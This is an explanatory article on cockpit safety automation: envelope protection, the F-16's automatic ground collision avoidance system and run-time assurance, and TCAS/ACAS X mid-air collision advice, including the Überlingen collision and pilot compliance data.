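On balance, the Hudson ditching supports hard limits. The captain was overloaded, flying slower than he intended, and pulling back on the stick as hard as he could close to the surface. In an aircraft with soft limits, he would have had to notice the stick shaker and stop pulling in time. He was a skilled pilot and might have managed it, but in the Colgan crash four weeks later, the captain kept pulling after the stick shaker activated, and the aircraft stalled.

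### What regulators require

The standard airliner rules were written for aircraft that a pilot can stall, so they require a stall warning and safe behaviour in the stall. These rules don't fit an aircraft with a hard angle-of-attack limit, so the regulator issues special conditions, which are additional or modified rules for a particular design.

For Airbus fly-by-wire types, the FAA's special conditions have typically required the flight envelope protection system, when working normally, to prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft by manoeuvring it. The protection must also cope with gusts and windshear. Other conditions limit how much the system can restrict the pilot, who must still be able to reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, 2 g with them extended, and a bank angle of about 65°.

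The protections must also come in smoothly and let the pilot change the flight path as needed. When the aircraft reaches several limits at once, the protections must not interact dangerously. These last requirements describe the Bilbao problem quite well, but a manufacturer can test only the combinations that somebody thinks of. Requiring tests with both pilots moving their sticks in gusty air would catch a repeat of the Bilbao problem, but might miss one that nobody has anticipated.

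Special conditions mostly set minimum standards for a protection the manufacturer has already chosen, so they don't settle whether limits should be hard or soft. A regulator can approve a hard limit if it leaves the pilot enough room to manoeuvre, or a soft limit if it gives enough warning.

### What accident data can show

Accident rates don't yet show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Comparing the A320 with its main competitor, the Boeing 737, would mostly test fly-by-wire against older technology, because the 737 has conventional controls and lacks the 777's envelope protection. The 777 has soft limits, but it is also difficult to compare with the A320 because it flies mainly long routes, with fewer take-offs and landings per flight hour and different crews and airlines.

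The relevant accidents are also too rare for crash records to show which design is safer. Suppose that aircraft with soft limits have one such crash in 10 million flights, and that hard limits would halve this rate. After 240 million flights with each design, the expected number of crashes would be 24 with soft limits and 12 with hard ones. That difference of 12 is twice its standard deviation, √(24 + 12) = 6, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, which have soft limits, have made far fewer than 240 million flights.

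Near-accidents would give an answer sooner, because crews get too slow much more often than they crash. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice the aircraft losing speed until the high angle-of-attack protection triggered. The incident began much like the Colgan accident but ended without damage, according to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014). But a month after the Colgan crash, another of the airline's crews also got too slow in a Q400 while approaching Burlington, Vermont. According to the NTSB, that captain lowered the nose and added power, and the stick shaker stopped within 5 seconds.

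One incident of each kind is too little evidence to compare the designs. Airlines record enough data to find many more, and researchers could compare how much speed and height crews lost in each design after the first warning or protection came on. They would have to allow for the systems activating at different points, since the Q400's shaker comes on much earlier than usual in icing mode. Even a large study would measure the benefits of hard limits better than their drawbacks, because it would miss the rare emergency in which exceeding a limit saves the aircraft.

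## Automatic recovery from an imminent ground collision

An aircraft can fly into a mountain without leaving its flight envelope, so envelope protection won't prevent that kind of crash. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters. The system takes the controls for a few seconds and pulls the aircraft up.

In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, a load that drains blood from the brain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the turn became a dive from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Spoken warnings in the cockpit and the instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the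 aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Pilots who pass out this way are unconscious for an average of 12 seconds and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Automation that waited for the student to confirm would almost certainly have let the aircraft crash.

### The algorithm

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, Auto GCAS repeats these steps:

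1. It finds the aircraft's position on the map, using GPS and the aircraft's motion sensors.
2. It scans the map ahead and draws a profile of the highest ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
4. It compares this path with the terrain profile plus a safety margin.
5. If the path stays clear, it does nothing. If the path touches the profile, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

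In step 3, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery, not its current path. Pilots deliberately dive at the ground when attacking ground targets, so a system that checked only the current path would interrupt every such attack. The recovery path touches the terrain only when hardly any time is left. Before the system takes over, arrowheads converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

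### How much height a delay costs

If the pull-up follows part of a circle, the height it uses is roughly:

height lost = speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ ((load factor − 1) × 9.8 m/s²)

The formula subtracts 1 from the load factor because about 1 g of lift only balances the aircraft's weight. At 200 metres per second in a 30° dive, a 5 g pull-up loses about 137 metres by this formula, or 134 by a more exact calculation. Until the pull-up starts, the aircraft loses 200 × sin(30°) = 100 metres every second. A 3-second wait for confirmation therefore loses 300 metres, more than twice the height lost in the pull-up.

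| Dive angle at 200 m/s | Height lost in a 5 g pull-up | Height lost in a 3-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 16 metres | 104 metres |
| 30° | 137 metres | 300 metres |
| 60° | 510 metres | 520 metres |

These figures assume that the aircraft is already upright. If it first needs a second to roll upright in the 30° dive, it loses another 100 metres.

The table also shows why Auto GCAS does not pull up at a fixed height. A height safe for a 60° dive would be far too high for a 10° one, and pilots flying low on purpose would constantly trigger the system. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude instead of the terrain scan and kept the automatic recovery manoeuvre.

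### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The developers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions" (Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*). Hobbs and colleagues give more detailed rules under each.

| Requirement | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one. The system stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack and at very low speed. |
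| Do not interfere | The system stays inactive during landing. The pilot can turn it off or choose how much protection it gives. It notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. The terrain map must be accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries. |
| Prevent collisions | The system acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a margin. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. |

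Preventing collisions ranks last among Auto GCAS's requirements. The order matters when the requirements conflict, as they do after a sensor failure. If the motion sensors wrongly indicated which way was up, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its subsystems and shuts itself off after a fault, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

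Turning off automatic recovery when a sensor fails is a good tradeoff if faults and pilot emergencies are independent. Suppose a sensor fails on 1 flight in 10,000, and a pilot needs saving on 1 flight in 100,000. Both would happen on only 1 flight in a billion, whereas a system that trusted the failed sensor could endanger a healthy aircraft on 1 flight in 10,000.

The pilot can choose between a normal mode and a minimum mode, which reduces the safety margins for flying very low. A disoriented pilot who realises that something is wrong can also start a recovery manually. According to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), the developers added this option because disorientation is a common cause of ground collisions.

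Once a recovery has begun, the pilot can stop it or pull harder. The first pilot saved by Auto GCAS pulled 7 g, which lifted the aircraft away from the ground sooner than the automatic 5 g would have. Letting the pilot stop a recovery is riskier, because a disoriented pilot might fight a correct one, as the Colgan captain fought the stick pusher. But a pilot who couldn't stop a recovery would have no defence against a false activation that the fault checks had missed.

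### What "nuisance-free" means

Hobbs and colleagues call an activation nuisance-free if it comes after the moment when an aware pilot would already have pulled up. Engineers measure this with "time available", which is how much longer the system could delay the recovery before the aircraft would just scrape the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated their own timing and anxiety. Based on the results, the developers count any activation with less than 1.5 seconds available as nuisance-free. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds available.

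In the 30° dive, each second of time available adds 100 metres of clearance at the lowest point. A pilot who pulls up with 1.5 seconds available clears the ground by 150 metres, while the automation clears it by 25 to 80 metres.

A system that waits for the pilot's confirmation can't meet this standard. To give the pilot 3 seconds to approve, it would have to propose the recovery with more than 3 seconds available, at least 1.5 seconds before an alert pilot would normally pull up. Proposals that early would interrupt many ordinary attack runs, and pilots would learn to reject them. A system that acts without confirmation can trigger later, as in the ridge example.

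Burns counted six earlier warning systems on the F-16 and said that they often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. They also couldn't help an unconscious pilot. The accident rate per flight hour did not change after the Air Force added all six.

Pilots accepted the automatic takeover partly because it happens only at the last moment. According to Mark Skoog of NASA in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, they reasoned that any pilot with a split second left before impact had clearly misunderstood the situation, and they told him, "Take me out of the loop." Skoog found senior officers on the ground harder to convince.

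A late trigger also needs a strong pull-up. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines a nuisance-free recovery as timely, meaning that the aircraft's closest approach to the ground equals the safety margin, and aggressive, meaning that at least one control command is at its permitted maximum. In the 30° dive, a 3 g pull-up would lose 273 metres instead of 137, so it would have to start about 1.4 seconds earlier. That would use up almost all of the 1.5 seconds, and a pilot who could have pulled harder might think the intervention unnecessary.

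### The record on the F-16

Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions, which killed 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The technology was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found it unusable because it left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Shapiro credits Mapes's analysis with reviving the programme.

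Development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed engineer who saw the aircraft kick up dust from the desert floor on the last flight without a nuisance activation. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because test pilots choose their dives and an emergency may involve a situation nobody tested.

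Auto GCAS made its first save in November 2014, two months after installation began, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. It had saved four F-16s by May 2016, seven by 2019 and 12 by 2022. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, figures the head of its Israeli branch repeated in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count may be out of date, because the number of aircraft is the same as in 2022.

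Counting a recovery as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The first pilot was conscious and pulled harder than the automation, so he might conceivably have recovered alone, but the unconscious student almost certainly could not have. Most of the saves are probably real, because the system activates only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

In 2012, the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The system has already saved more than 10 people and nearly 14 aircraft, so the forecast looks low.

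Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system could have prevented 98% of past F-16 deaths from ground collisions, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths. This developer's estimate is probably optimistic, since a real system can be off, faulty or inhibited when a pilot needs it. Counts of saves leave out equipped aircraft that still hit the ground. Comparing collisions per flight hour before and after installation would be a better test.

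Hobbs and colleagues summarise studies which found that pilots' trust in the system depended heavily on avoiding false activations. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable, and they recognised the roll and pull-up from their own training. They also liked having an off switch, which fits an experiment by Itoh and colleagues in which people tended to lose trust in imperfect automation they could not interrupt.

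### The F-35, older F-16s and the US Navy

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported plans to install Auto GCAS on the F-35 in about 2024, but the Air Force Research Laboratory says the system was transferred to that aircraft in 2019. Lockheed Martin expects the system to protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and the F-35 programme office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's life.

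Older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, so engineers had to add digital hardware before they could install the software. The delay has mattered most in Taiwan. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 in December 2025 and dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. Taiwan had not yet fitted Auto GCAS to these aircraft.

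A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system depends on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) that the United States released new flight-control software for testing in July 2026.

The US Navy is adding automatic recovery to its F/A-18s more than a decade after the Air Force began with the F-16. It has started with the Marine Corps' older Hornets. Their system warns the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't respond, levels the wings and pulls up rapidly. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights, including 16 specifically to check for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The testers found only minor anomalies, and the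 Navy planned to begin installation in early 2026.

Older F/A-18 Hornets have manual throttles, so the automation can move the flight controls but not reduce engine power. This can make a recovery harder, because the height lost in a pull-up increases with the square of the speed. An aircraft that is 10% faster loses about 21% more height. NAVAIR suggests that the automation in newer F/A-18s may be able to control the throttle too.

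The Navy requested $18 million in its 2026 budget for automatic ground collision avoidance on the newer Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version, the Growler. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes the Navy's admission that the technology could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing it.

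### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a controller while it operates and overrides unsafe commands. The controller may be a person, or software too complex for engineers to test in every situation, such as a neural network.

The basic version, called the Simplex architecture, has a primary controller, a backup, a monitor and a switch. On the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller, and the roll and pull-up is the backup. The monitor predicts whether the backup would still work, and the switch gives control to the pilot or the backup. Engineers can concentrate on proving that the monitor, the switch and the backup are reliable, however unpredictable the primary controller is.

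The monitor has to recognise danger before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car 2 feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The car is safe only if:

distance to the wall ≥ speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore brake just before the distance to the obstacle drops to 25 metres. Real terrain is too irregular for such a simple formula, so Auto GCAS simulates the aircraft's recovery path.

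Simulation lets the monitor handle new terrain without calculating every safe position in advance, but a long prediction is more sensitive to errors. A single backup manoeuvre can also make the system too cautious, because it may pull up when the pilot could safely have turned away. This matters little in an F-16, which can pull up so hard that the predicted path is short.

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot only once the recovery has put the aircraft on a collision-free course. If it returned control earlier, an unconscious pilot's aircraft could drop back into danger and trigger the system again.

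### Filters that adjust commands gradually

A switch takes all of the pilot's authority at once. Some newer systems instead change the pilot's command gradually as the aircraft approaches a limit. Many use a control barrier function, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. In a simple version, the filter allows:

maximum speed towards the limit = k × distance to the limit

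If k is 0.5 per second, an aircraft 200 metres above a minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 metres per second, but only 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres above it. The filter usually calculates the smallest change to the pilot's command needed to satisfy the rule. It must also account for how quickly the aircraft can respond, or it could allow a descent that the aircraft can't stop in time.

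Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of a related filter, Guardrails, on the VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre to find out how close the aircraft is to danger, then mixes the two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The number λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from the limit and rises towards 1 as it gets closer. If the pilot commands 1 g, the backup commands 5 g, and λ is 0.25, the aircraft pulls 2 g. The pilot still influences the flight path unless λ reaches 1.

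The researchers flew 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on load factor, altitude and horizontal position, alone and in combination. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real fighter. But if the scenarios were a random sample, 14 successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. Staying above a set altitude is also easier than avoiding a mountain when the map is inaccurate.

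Gradual filters may conflict with the nuisance-free standard, because they start to act before the last moment. A pilot in an attack run could feel the aircraft resisting a dive that was still safe. Altunkaya and Özkol try to solve this by adjusting a barrier function to the aircraft's speed, pitch and bank, so that it acts late and strongly. In 850 simulated dives of an F-16, their system avoided the ground 849 times without a nuisance activation. It has not been tested with real sensors or pilots, and a designer would want to know what caused the one failure.

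Blending seems most useful for alert pilots who want to fly close to a limit. An unconscious pilot gains nothing from partial control, and a limp arm resting on the stick could weaken the recovery.

### Why airliners still rely on warnings

Modern airliners already carry terrain maps and satellite navigation, and many have fly-by-wire controls, but the pilot still has to pull up to avoid the ground. In 2018, a test pilot who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems predicted that airliners would have automatic recovery before long, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for it in the near future.

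Airline accidents of this kind declined sharply after ground-proximity warnings were introduced, but warnings in the F-16 did not change its accident rate. Airline crews have two pilots, usually have more time to react, and seldom experience the forces that make fighter pilots pass out.

Waiting also loses less clearance when an aircraft climbs slowly. If an airliner is flying level at 130 metres per second towards a ridge and can climb 1 metre for every 10 metres it travels, waiting 3 seconds takes it 390 metres closer and reduces its clearance by 39 metres. The fighter in a 30° dive loses 300 metres in the same time, so the case for skipping confirmation is weaker for the airliner.

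But the same slow climb makes automatic recovery harder to design. If the ridge is 500 metres above the airliner, the climb has to start 5 kilometres away, about 38 seconds before the ridge. An error in the predicted wind, weight or engine power has much longer to build up than in a fighter's pull-up. The automation needs a bigger margin to allow for this, which means more false activations. (An airliner can climb more steeply for a short time by giving up speed, but can't keep this up.)

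Climbing straight ahead may also be the wrong response. Burns gave the example of a heavily loaded C-130 transport, which might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) and *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) describe flight-tested systems that consider several escape paths for such aircraft. Such a system can wait until only one path is left and take it just before it disappears. Near a busy airport, however, a sudden turn could put an airliner in the way of other aircraft.

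Landing is another technical obstacle. Auto GCAS stays inactive while an F-16 lands, but an airliner version that did the same would give no protection on final approach, where Asiana flight 214 hit a seawall. If it stayed active, it would have to distinguish a dangerous descent from a normal landing. In tests, a version for light aircraft activated needlessly on over 30% of flights, especially near airports.

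The manufacturer would also have to prove that the automation was safe enough for passengers. Civil rules limit the most serious failures to about one in a billion flight hours, which is too rare to demonstrate with any practical number of test flights alone. The automation couldn't copy the F-16's 5 g pull-up, because that is twice the load an airliner must withstand in normal service and would throw anyone without a seat belt to the floor.

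Some other obstacles are commercial or political. Airlines would have to pay to modify older airliners without fly-by-wire controls, and pilots might object to giving up authority for a system they would almost never need.

An airliner could use a version that warns first and acts only if the crew doesn't respond, as on the Navy's older Hornets. In the ridge example, giving the crew 10 seconds to respond would reduce clearance by 130 metres. To compensate, the automation would have to warn 10 seconds earlier, which would cause more false warnings at airports near mountains.

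## Mid-air collision avoidance: advice to the pilot or automatic manoeuvre

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, may be advising the pilots of both aircraft at the same moment, whereas a terrain warning involves only one crew. If one crew ignores the advice, the aircraft can still collide even if the other crew follows theirs perfectly.

The United States made TCAS compulsory after an airliner and a small private aircraft collided near Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that the board made 116 recommendations about mid-air collisions in the two decades to 1987, including 11 for such a system.

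### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The delay in each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. TCAS then estimates:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots get a quarter of a nautical mile closer every second, so when they are 10 nautical miles apart, TCAS estimates that they will meet in 40 seconds. TCAS also alerts when aircraft come within a set distance of each other, because two aircraft drifting together slowly could nearly touch while the estimated time was still long.

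The first alert is a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with a symbol on the display. Pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the threat remains, a resolution advisory such as "Climb, climb" follows, usually 10 to 15 seconds later. This advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, and earlier at higher altitudes. TCAS only advises climbing, descending or changing vertical speed, because it can't measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough to choose a safe turn.

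When both aircraft have the full system, the two units coordinate by radio. If one selects a climb, it signals the other not to climb. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one changes.

The logic allows the pilot 5 seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory and 2.5 seconds if TCAS later strengthens or reverses it. The NTSB quotes these times from the manual of PSA Airlines, an American regional carrier. Five seconds would be short for diagnosing a fault, but the pilot has much less to work out here because the traffic advisory has already given a warning and the resolution advisory specifies the manoeuvre.

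### Why both crews have to follow the advice

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and get resolution advisories 25 seconds before closest approach. TCAS is designed for each pilot to respond after 5 seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With that response, each aircraft is about 460 feet from its original altitude when they pass.

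| First aircraft | Second aircraft | Vertical separation as they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 seconds | Descends after 5 seconds | 920 feet |
| Climbs after 5 seconds | Descends after 10 seconds | 800 feet |
| Climbs after 5 seconds | Stays level | 460 feet |
| Climbs after 5 seconds | Also climbs after 5 seconds | 0 feet |

Each second that a pilot delays responding to an advisory reduces the separation between the aircraft by 25 feet, which usually still leaves a reasonable margin. Ignoring the advisory halves the separation. Manoeuvring in the opposite direction removes all of it, including what the other crew gained by responding correctly.

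A pilot may have a good reason to disobey a TCAS advisory, such as a different instruction from the controller or sight of an aircraft that makes the advisory seem unnecessary. But the controller may not know about the advisories, and the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Even a pilot with better information than TCAS has no quick way to tell the other crew about a different plan. A manoeuvre that is sensible on its own can therefore be the worst choice when the other crew is following its advisory.

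### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued an advisory to descend.

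The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had advised a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew kept descending. The DHL crew followed their own advisory to descend. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

This accident is an example of the last row of the table. The Tupolev crew obeyed a controller who was legally responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, so they were not reckless. The German investigators found that the rules and manuals of the time were incomplete or contradictory about which instruction took priority. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the resolution advisory. PSA's manual also requires them to comply, even against air traffic control instructions, unless this would endanger the flight.

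TCAS could already reverse an advisory in 2002, but it did not do so at Überlingen. A reversal telling the DHL crew to climb might have saved both aircraft. Engineers improved the reversal logic in version 7.1 to detect more reliably when one aircraft is not following its advisory. Reversals are a useful backup, but the crew that followed the first advisory still has to reverse its manoeuvre with perhaps 15 seconds left.

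### How often pilots comply

Clear rules haven't made all pilots respond to TCAS as its designers assumed they would. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the system, reported on radar recordings of resolution advisories around Boston. Only about one response in eight was as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. Nearly two-thirds were in the right direction but too late or too weak, and about a quarter were in the opposite direction.

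If a quarter of pilots went the wrong way in every encounter between two equipped aircraft, and their choices were independent, both would go the right way 56% of the time. In 38% of encounters, exactly one would go the wrong way and cancel the other's manoeuvre. (In the remaining 6%, both would go the wrong way, which would often separate them anyway.)

The danger was much smaller than 38%. Some of the Boston pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the advisory, and many advisories come in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. The results are also old and come from one busy area. They are good evidence that pilots treat resolution advisories as advice, but poor evidence of how pilots behave when a collision is imminent.

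Needless advisories may be part of the reason pilots do not always follow TCAS. The NTSB describes two common kinds. An aircraft climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger an advisory even though its pilot is about to level off. TCAS can also issue one when pilots are keeping clear of each other by sight, at distances that are legal but shorter than usual, because it makes no allowance for this. Both kinds may sound exactly the same as the advisories that pilots most need to follow.

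### When the autopilot flies the advisory

On most airliners, a pilot disconnects the autopilot to follow a resolution advisory. Airbus changed this on the A380 in 2009 and later on its other fly-by-wire airliners. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, it stays on and flies the required climb or descent. If it is off, the pilot flies the same manoeuvre by following the flight director, which shows where to point the nose. After the conflict, the aircraft returns to its earlier altitude.

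The pilot does not need to confirm the manoeuvre but can disconnect the autopilot at any time and fly manually. If a startled pilot does nothing, the aircraft therefore still follows the advisory, which an older aircraft would not do.

In the earlier example, an autopilot that starts the manoeuvre after 1 second moves the aircraft about 560 feet, 100 feet more than a pilot who starts after 5 seconds. That gain is fairly small. The larger benefit should come from preventing responses that are too weak or opposite to the advice, if crews leave the autopilot connected. The autopilot also avoids pulling too hard, which can injure people in the cabin or carry the aircraft into the path of a third aircraft.

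The harm from a false activation is usually modest too. A needless change of a few hundred feet may disrupt air traffic control, but the pilot can reverse it within seconds. The expected-value criterion therefore favours automatic action, even though the pilot often has enough time to respond. The main reason for acting without confirmation here is that two crews have to carry out one plan, whereas in the F-16's terrain system it is speed.

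Data from actual flights could show whether crews with the Airbus system respond faster and override fewer correct advisories. Collisions between equipped airliners are too rare to show this. The automation doesn't protect against a wrong altitude from the other aircraft's transponder, and could accurately follow the resulting advisory into a collision. It also doesn't help when the autopilot is off, as it often is in the last part of a visual approach.

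### How ACAS X calculates its advice

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules and adjusted them when tests or accidents revealed a problem. For its successor, ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead specified what could happen in an encounter and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then calculated the best advice.

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts:

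- **The state.** This includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they come close horizontally, and any advisory already in force.
- **The actions.** Each second, the system can stay silent or issue, strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory.
- **The probabilities.** Either aircraft may speed up or slow its climb or descent unexpectedly, and the pilot may respond late.
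- **The costs.** A collision has a very high cost. An alert has a small one, and so does a reversal, to discourage needless or confusing advice.

Dynamic programming finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time. The penalty for waiting now is the average penalty of the states that might come next, assuming the system chooses the best action at each later step.

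Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10, and the system can alert 30, 20 or 10 seconds before closest approach. In each 10-second interval, there is a 50% chance that the other aircraft turns away or levels off. If the system alerts, the remaining chance of a collision is 0.1% at 30 seconds, 0.2% at 20 and 5% at 10. If nobody ever alerts and the other aircraft keeps coming, they collide. (These are again invented figures.)

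| Time left | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 + 5% × 1,000 = 60 | 50% × 1,000 = 500 | Alert |
| 20 seconds | 10 + 0.2% × 1,000 = 12 | 50% × 60 = 30 | Alert |
| 30 seconds | 10 + 0.1% × 1,000 = 11 | 50% × 12 = 6 | Wait |

The system should wait at 30 seconds and alert at 20 if the threat is still there. Half of the threats will have gone away by then, so waiting halves the number of alerts.

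The best time to alert depends on how quickly the pilot responds. Suppose slow responses raise the chance of a collision to 2% after an alert with 20 seconds left, and to 20% after one with 10 seconds left. Alerting at 20 seconds then has an expected penalty of 30. At 30 seconds, the expected penalty is 15 for waiting and 11 for alerting, so the system should alert immediately, even though this doubles the number of alerts. If the aircraft instead responded automatically, and the chance of a collision was only 0.2% even after an alert at 10 seconds, the system could wait until then and would alert in only a quarter of the encounters.

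TCAS assumes that pilots respond after a fixed delay, but ACAS X can account for uncertainty about that delay. In a simple version, the pilot has the same chance of responding in every second that passes. If that chance is 1 in 6, the average delay is 5 seconds, but 16% of pilots still haven't responded after 10. The system then favours advice that would still allow the aircraft to avoid a collision if the pilot responded late, such as an earlier alert or a direction that it is unlikely to have to reverse.

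Engineers do this calculation in advance and store the results in a large table that the equipment uses in flight. Sensors give only an approximate state, so the equipment weighs the entries for the states that the aircraft might be in. The table stays fixed until engineers replace it, so the system doesn't change its behaviour with experience, although the NTSB describes the algorithms as "machine learning-based".

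Simulations by the FAA suggested that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20% and reduces alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. This is impressive because reducing alerts usually means missing more threats. But the result depends on how well the simulated encounters and pilots match real ones. Engineers must also use judgment to set the penalties for alerts and other outcomes. If they set the penalty for an alert too high, the system will give the wrong advice even if its calculations are correct.

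### Uncrewed aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and the aircraft can carry out the advice automatically. Waiting for a remote pilot's approval would delay the manoeuvre, because the advisory has to travel over a radio link and the pilot's command has to travel back. If the link failed, the pilot could not approve the manoeuvre and the aircraft would be unprotected.

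A sharp manoeuvre also can't injure passengers on the drone, because it carries none. But the crew of an airliner that meets the drone still depend on it to carry out its half of the coordinated manoeuvre, so an automatic response protects them too. The remaining problem is small aircraft without transponders, which the drone has to detect with its own radar or another onboard sensor. A false detection could make it swerve when no aircraft is there.

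### Why the advice stops near the ground

TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below about 900 feet above the ground in a descent and below about 1,100 feet in a climb. It also silences the spoken traffic advisory below 400 feet in a descent and 600 feet in a climb. These limits prevent many nuisance alerts near airports, as well as instructions to descend when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground.

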